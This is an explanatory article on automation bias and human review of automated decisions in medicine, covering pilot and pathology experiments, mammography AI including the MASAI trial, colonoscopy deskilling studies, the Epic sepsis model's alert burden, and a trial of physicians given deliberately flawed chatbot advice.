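# Humans in the loop in care, medicine and justice: where judgement was automated and what went wrong

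## What it means to keep a human in the loop, and how people fail at it

A human in the loop is a person who must decide or approve before an automated system's output takes effect. Hospitals, insurers, courts, police forces and schools use this arrangement when they hand part of a judgement to software but want a doctor, judge or caseworker to remain answerable for the result. They rely on that person to notice when the software is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people do notice, and their findings depend a good deal on the task, the person and the method of counting.

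PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on patient safety, describes an ordinary case in which a human check failed. A hospital patient was due 300 mg of Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug, but the screen of the ward's automated dispensing cabinet showed diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The nurse noticed that the screen didn't match the patient's medication record, but assumed the screen was right and gave the diltiazem. Staff found the mistake the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and pulse had dropped.

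People can have several different roles alongside a machine like that cabinet. Under *advice to a human decider*, software offers a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the decision, as when a judge reads a risk score before setting bail. Under *human sign-off*, the system prepares the decision and a person must approve it before anything happens. Under *human supervision of exceptions*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in; engineers call this a human *on* the loop. Under *full replacement*, nobody looks at the individual case.

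*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reprints an older scale of ten levels of automation that makes finer distinctions. Levels 2 to 4 are advice, ranging from a full list of options to a single suggestion. Level 5 is sign-off, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. Levels 6 and 7 are forms of supervision. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. The step from level 4 to level 5 is smaller in practice than on paper, because a person who adopts the single suggestion every time has turned advice into sign-off even though the rules are the same.

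The nurse's mistake is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. It can lead to commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. People also fail in the opposite direction, through alert fatigue. Staff on a ward where monitors sound all day for no good reason stop responding to them, and so miss the alarm that matters.

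Deskilling happens more slowly. People who rely on a system for a task lose the ability to do it unaided, and researchers have looked for this effect in doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI help. It is likely to do the most harm where people supervise only the exceptions. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes people whose skills have weakened under automation and who are unprepared when they have to take back control. In practice, that will often be when the case is difficult.

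Nominal review is sign-off by a person who lacks the time, the information or the authority to reach a different decision. It is more the institution's failing than the reviewer's, because even a conscientious reviewer can give only nominal review with a few seconds for each file.

### Origins in the cockpit

Research on automation bias began in aviation, when airliners had computers that diagnosed faults as well as flying the aircraft. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights in which they could make errors of both omission and commission. The researchers saw the bias as a mental shortcut in which people rely on an automated cue instead of searching properly for information.

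*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes a trial with pilots that shows how strong the pull to follow a computer can be. During a flight, a warning display indicated an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they had five other indicators of an engine fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the display alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

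That trial had no group flying without the display, so it could not show how much of the error the automation had caused. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, made that comparison. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

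Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's discussion section gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the mean she reports implies about 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, even though a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one.

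The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%, so it is hard to attribute their errors to too much trust. The students who erred most tended to be those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, and that it made their responses more accurate. The aid did improve accuracy overall, even though it introduced a new kind of error. Over all 100 events, the aided group scored 88.67 and the unaided group 83.68. This pattern recurs in the medical studies.

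Skitka then tested remedies on 144 more students. She gave some a second crew member, told some that they must verify every instruction, and added the word "Verify" to each message for others. None of these measures reduced omission or commission errors. Explicit training about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omissions. These were students pressing buttons for course credit, so one should not rely on the exact numbers. Still, the result is discouraging for any institution that hopes to fix a weak check by adding a second person.

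### Measuring the bias

A wrong decision made with a computer's help is not in itself evidence of automation bias, because the person might have got the case wrong alone. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians predictions, warnings or recommendations about a patient) and proposed a measure that accounts for this. The experimenter records a person's unaided judgement, shows them the system's advice, and counts the cases in which they abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one that the system suggested. Researchers call these cases negative consultations, and they made up between 6% and 11% of cases in the earlier studies reviewed.

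In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure before a genetic test because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time seeing an AI cell detector's estimate for each. This was a working detector, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing.

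That made 560 aided readings. In 67 of them the expert crossed the 25% line, the only one that mattered for the test, to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake and 38 overturned a correct judgement, which gives an automation bias rate of 38 in 560, or about 7%. Yet the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under a ten-second countdown.

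The 7% is a share of all aided readings, including those in which the AI was right, so a *wrong* suggestion must overturn a correct judgement more often than that. However, some of the 38 may have occurred only because people judging a hard image twice don't always reach the same answer. The experts never made a second unaided reading, so the design cannot separate this variation from the influence of the AI.

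Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the advice moved experts' estimates, whether or not they crossed the line. They divided the distance an expert moved from the first estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance left to the AI's figure. An expert who moved from 20% to 30% after the AI gave 40% would score 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5; ignoring the AI scores 0 and adopting its figure scores 1. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent (19 in 280 readings either way), but the resulting estimates were further off, by an average of 27.8 points against 19.4. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

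### When review adds errors

Goddard's measure covers people who follow a system when they should not. Reviewers can also reject correct output, which matters more than one might expect when the system is accurate.

Suppose a system handles 100 cases and gets 2 of them wrong. A reviewer checks all 100, catches half of the system's errors, and overrides (departs from) 3% of its correct recommendations. The reviewer removes 1 error but adds 2.94 (3% of the 98 correct cases), so review raises the total from 2 errors to 3.94.

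In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(1 − *e*)

and review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than *w*(1 − *e*). In the example, *w* would have to fall below about 1%. Sharper eyes alone would not be enough: a reviewer who caught *both* of the system's errors would still add 2.94 and leave things worse than no review at all. Nor is it obvious that one should tell reviewers to be more sceptical. That will probably raise *c* and *w* together, and at this error rate one percentage point of *w* costs as much as 49 points of *c* gain. A purely nominal reviewer has *c* and *w* both at zero, and changes nothing except whose name is on the decision.

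Several things would reverse the result. With the same reviewer, reviewing every case would reduce errors if the system erred in more than about 5.7% of them. The institution could also send the reviewer only the doubtful cases. If it could pick out 10 cases that included both errors, the reviewer would remove 1 error and add 0.24, leaving 1.24 errors in total. And if letting a system error through does more than about three times the harm of a wrong override, as a missed tumour might compared with a needless second scan, reviewing every case would reduce total harm even at the original error rates.

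The example's figures are hypothetical, but people in experiments do override correct advice fairly often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested how members of the American public and cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used AI advice on an identification task. The 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

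### How general is the bias?

Researchers disagree about how far the older findings apply to current AI tools and to professionals at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

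Ziadeh and Knoche are more doubtful. Among the studies of explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their output) in their survey, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their own work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did their own kind of task, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no reason to check the advice properly.

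This is a plausible explanation of much of the literature, but it rests on very few studies, and the survey reports a total of nine positive findings while its subgroups add up to ten. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that few studies had tested automation bias for statistical significance against a control condition. Where the bias did appear, it seemed to be associated with mental load, typically in diagnostic tasks where the system's output was complicated to verify.

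Expertise doesn't fully protect people either. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were doing their own job, though in a simulator. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested experts on a routine task in their own field and found that they still abandoned some correct judgements. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. It seems most likely that expertise and a real stake in the outcome reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. Long familiarity with a system may even increase the bias, since PSQH notes findings that such familiarity can lead clinicians to doubt their own instincts.

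The question is more open for generative AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that these systems make automation bias more likely, because their assured language can convey more confidence than the content deserves. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

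## AI readers in breast screening and colonoscopy

Radiologists have read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with the help of software since the late 1990s, long before generative AI came into wide use. The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. CAD marked areas of the image that might be cancer, and a radiologist decided whether each one warranted further tests.

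### The first generation of mammogram software

American radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised what it paid for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. There was still little evidence that CAD made readings more accurate, so the higher payment probably did more than the evidence to spread its use.

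NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice, by Joshua Fenton and colleagues. They examined 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 centres between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the centres adopted CAD during that time. With CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women for further tests and 20% more women had a biopsy, with no clear gain in early detection. NEJM Clinician reported that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist correctly clears, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Among a thousand women without cancer, that means about 128 false alarms instead of 98.

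Lehman and colleagues compared readings with and without CAD, using 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity hardly differed, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. These results address the possible objection that Fenton studied CAD too early, when many images were on film and radiologists were still learning to use it.

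Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with CAD, at 83.3% against 89.6%. Lehman and colleagues rightly urge caution about this subgroup, because the radiologists used CAD at some sites and not at others, and the sites may have differed in other ways. But the result fits an earlier experiment they cite, in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions when CAD had left them unmarked. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error when their aid failed to flag an event.

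The marks were also a burden. On the most optimistic estimate, a radiologist using CAD would find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, and would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to do so. Few people could give each mark serious attention. By 2015 Fenton was urging Medicare to stop paying for CAD, in a commentary that The Hospitalist adapted as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

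### When the advice is wrong

CAD may have failed only because the software was poor. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues removed software quality as a factor by making up the AI's suggestions themselves. They asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them a category that an AI system had supposedly chosen. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

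*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews the results by radiologists' experience. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

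These alarming drops overstate the harm done by wrong advice alone. Each is the difference between scores with right suggestions and scores with wrong ones, so it includes the help from the right suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones. A radiologist given no suggestion would presumably have scored somewhere in between. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

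*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment that did include an unaided baseline. Nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they could see the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune, especially given Dratsch's result, but in both experiments the least experienced readers were the most easily misled.

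### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because two people catch more cancers than one. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to sustain this. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed a second reader.

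Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two arms. In the control arm, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other arm, a commercial system, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also gave the radiologists detection support as they read.

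A radiologist therefore read every image, whatever its score. The AI arm needed 44% less reading work because fewer images got a second reading. If two readings per woman is the norm, a 44% cut leaves 1.12 readings per woman, so roughly one mammogram in eight must have gone to a second reader.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. This rate is a good test of a screening method because it counts cancers the readers missed, even when every reader had passed the mammogram as clear. The table also shows the rate of cancers found at screening, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives from an earlier analysis of the trial.

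| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 20%. The interval cancer rate in the AI arm was 0.88 times the rate in the control arm (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI arm passed narrowly, because 18% is below the 20% margin.

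Passing the non-inferiority test does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the central estimate as an established effect, which the trial could not show. Given the arm sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 20% margin is not a natural boundary either. It would have allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, and whether that is acceptable in return for cutting radiologists' reading work by almost half is a value judgement. Nobody had to make that judgement, because the estimated rate was lower with AI.

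The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been diagnosed later, when treatment is harder, and some might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but confirming it would require results from later screening rounds and, eventually, data on deaths.

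The software version also matters. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms and found that the older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, cancers without the top score would have had only one reader. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that installs the newer version would therefore divide the work differently from the trial. This change looks like an improvement, but other updates may not be.

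### Colonoscopy and the question of deskilling

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist steers a camera through the bowel and has to spot growths on live video, whereas a mammogram can wait for a second reader. Current AI systems draw a box around a suspected growth as it comes into view. The most important growths to find are adenomas, which can turn into cancer and which the endoscopist can remove on the spot. The usual measure of an endoscopist's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points.

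Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI in late 2021 in a trial that switched it on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre while staff got used to the system. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

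Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 unaided procedures, or 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734), which was higher than the unaided rate in the same months but no higher than the rate before AI was introduced.

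If the AI was the cause, the consequences go beyond Poland. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the randomised trials compared AI-assisted colonoscopies with unaided ones done by doctors who were also using AI. If working with AI had made those doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy, the trials would have overstated the benefit of AI.

But a before-and-after comparison can't establish what caused the drop, because anything else that changed at the same time could explain it. The study had no control group of similar endoscopists who worked through the same winter without ever receiving AI. A large change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.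 The patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex does not capture. The endoscopists may also have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

Other details of the results are hard to explain by lost skill alone. The rate fell most at the centre where it started highest, by 12.1 points from 39.7%, as would be expected if that starting rate was partly luck. Among the endoscopists, the rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change too small to distinguish from none. Chance can explain why the highest rates fell furthest, but it less easily explains a fall at all four centres. The average number of *advanced* adenomas found per procedure, the ones closest to becoming cancer, did not change.

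If the endoscopists lost anything, it was probably attention rather than skill. Someone with 28 years' practice seems unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI left the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. A lapse of attention might end soon after the AI is removed, whereas a decayed skill would need retraining.

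### Replies and later studies

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as making sure that the camera has seen the whole bowel wall. They regard this as harmless so long as the institution preserves the abilities that people need when the tool fails. To that end they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of how each team performs with and without it.

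In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on, and inferred that the endoscopists were waiting for the software's boxes rather than searching. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect was real.

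Later evidence has mostly not supported it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed a Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates improved in those rooms, while those with low rates stayed about the same. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could have hidden a modest loss.

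*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway with 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced endoscopists, this share changed little over the three phases (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%). For the seven inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences among the patients, neither group's share changed significantly between the first and last phases.

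This does not refute the Polish result, because the two studies tested different conditions. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians did their last phase after AI use had ended. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once exposure to AI ends, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses, since three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the whole group had been gaining ordinary experience for about two years by then.

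A different problem is that trainees who learn with AI from the beginning may never acquire the unaided skill. The little evidence so far is reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, but it covered only six people and used past records rather than assigning anyone to a training method. Overall, the evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is weak. It is still possible that doctors slacken on the days between AI-assisted ones, which matters because software fails or is unavailable on ordinary working days.

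### Division of work, order of reading and choice of outcome

CAD added thousands of marks to the work of a radiologist who was often the only reader, whereas MASAI used its score mainly to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Using the score this way concentrates human effort on the mammograms most likely to show cancer, and does not depend on a reader weighing a suggestion correctly. But a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who may know that the software rated the mammogram as low risk. In MASAI this did not raise the interval cancer rate beyond the margin. The result can't be credited to the division of work alone, because Transpara is also a newer kind of software than CAD, and no trial here varied one without the other.

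The order of reading determines whether a person forms a judgement before seeing the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. A high enough AI score sent the mammogram to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could not make the two radiologists overlook anything, because they did not know what it had marked. Triple reading outperformed conventional double reading, but two radiologists still had to read every mammogram.

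An independent first judgement does not give complete protection, because people must still decide what to do with the AI's advice afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiologists in training to reassess mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, they did so about as often because the AI had pointed to something they had missed as because they trusted it over themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Blinding is also not strictly necessary, since MASAI's readers had AI support and still did well. In colonoscopy, blinding is hardly possible because the AI's box appears while the endoscopist is still searching, so unaided practice and separate records are more important there.

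The outcome a study measures may matter most. Early support for CAD came from laboratory studies of how well it marked cancers on selected mammograms, but it did not perform as well in the clinic. MASAI counted the cancers that appeared after screening, whereas most colonoscopy studies count adenomas. The link between adenoma counts and cancer may weaken when software does part of the finding. An endoscopist who finds many adenomas unaided is probably inspecting the bowel thoroughly, but software can raise the count by pointing out tiny growths that were already in view.

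Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found a possible sign of this in the Japanese data. Endoscopists found more invasive cancers without AI, and Henry and East suggested that the software was distracting them with trivial lesions. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the figures as 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it for invasive cancers, and 4.6% and 3.0% for high-grade adenomas. The counts in the reply fit those percentages only if the percentages are shares of the lesions found, not of the patients, and AI lowers such shares simply by finding more small adenomas. Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas is small (79 without AI and 72 with it, in groups of 2,356 each), but endoscopists still found about twice as many invasive cancers without AI (31 and 16).

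The reply points out that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. This seems the likelier explanation, but the study cannot confirm it because it did not assign patients at random. Evidence on actual cancers after colonoscopy is beginning to appear. HMP Global Learning Network reported on a large American study, presented at a conference in May 2026, in which 0.11% of patients developed colorectal cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. The result is encouraging, but the study compares one period with another, so it has the same weakness as the Polish study.

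## Sepsis alerts and diagnostic chatbots at the bedside

In mammography and colonoscopy, the software's output reaches a doctor who is already looking at the image. Hospital wards also use software that scores every patient at short intervals and interrupts staff with an alert when a score crosses a threshold. A chatbot usually gives advice only when a doctor asks for it. The main dangers are that staff ignore true alerts and that doctors accept wrong answers from chatbots.

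### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives, so even a few hours' warning would help. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from data in the record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

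*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, well below what the company had reported. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reported that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, which would be about 1,800 of some 2,700 cases, and often raised false alarms.

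Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers replied, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in later validations, so the model did worse than chance in at least one setting.

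### From false alarms to alert fatigue

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the original model with its successor on the same patients at four American health systems. The researchers set each model's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, only 7% to 14% of the hospital visits that the original model flagged involved sepsis, or about one in every 7 to 14.

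The ratio is poor largely because sepsis is rare, so even a much better model has this problem. At the University of Michigan, the newer version correctly cleared 83% of visits without sepsis. Out of every 1,000 visits there, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model caught 25 of them. But it also flagged 163 of the other 959. Staff would have had to check 188 flagged visits to find 25 cases, or about one in eight.

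Counting visits understates the burden, because the software recalculates each score every 15 minutes and one patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues found that the newer version produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours of an alert. A hospital would have to deal with the other alerts or silence them.

If a nurse receives 35 alerts for every true case, dismissing an alert is the right decision 34 times out of 35. If the alerts are independent, the chance that 20 in a row are all false is (34/35)²⁰, or about 56%. The nurse could easily go several shifts without seeing a true alert, and checking each one takes time from other patients. Alert fatigue can therefore develop even among careful staff, because ignoring alerts is usually sensible, but the habit will eventually lead the nurse to ignore a patient who has sepsis. The validation studies measured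 the model's accuracy, not how staff responded to it, so they do not show how many true alerts staff ignored.

### The second version

Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can adjust it using records of its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

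The new version is clearly better. Across 227,091 visits at the four health systems, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Between 13% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. When the model was right, its first warning came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The warning also tended to come before the doctors' first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

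However, a hospital can't just copy another's threshold. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100. The model also gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so a model that caught 60% of the rest would catch only 42% of all cases.

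Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but couldn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Wong and colleagues recommend adding a human step, such as a team meeting or a bedside check by a nurse, to separate true alerts from false ones. The study did not measure the model's effect on deaths, so whether all this saves lives is unknown. The model's reported accuracy may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both.

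### Wrong advice from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, that tested whether trained doctors would notice a chatbot's errors, which can read just as well as correct answers. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients) and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

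Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

The effect of an error on a doctor who read it was probably larger than 14 points. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the physicians who consulted ChatGPT, and only in the flawed cases, the gap there would be 14/(0.5 × 0.7), or 40 points. This estimate is rough because the physicians who chose to consult ChatGPT may have differed from the rest. Like Dratsch's experiment with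 radiologists, the trial also had no unaided group, so the gap includes the loss of helpful advice as well as the harm from errors.

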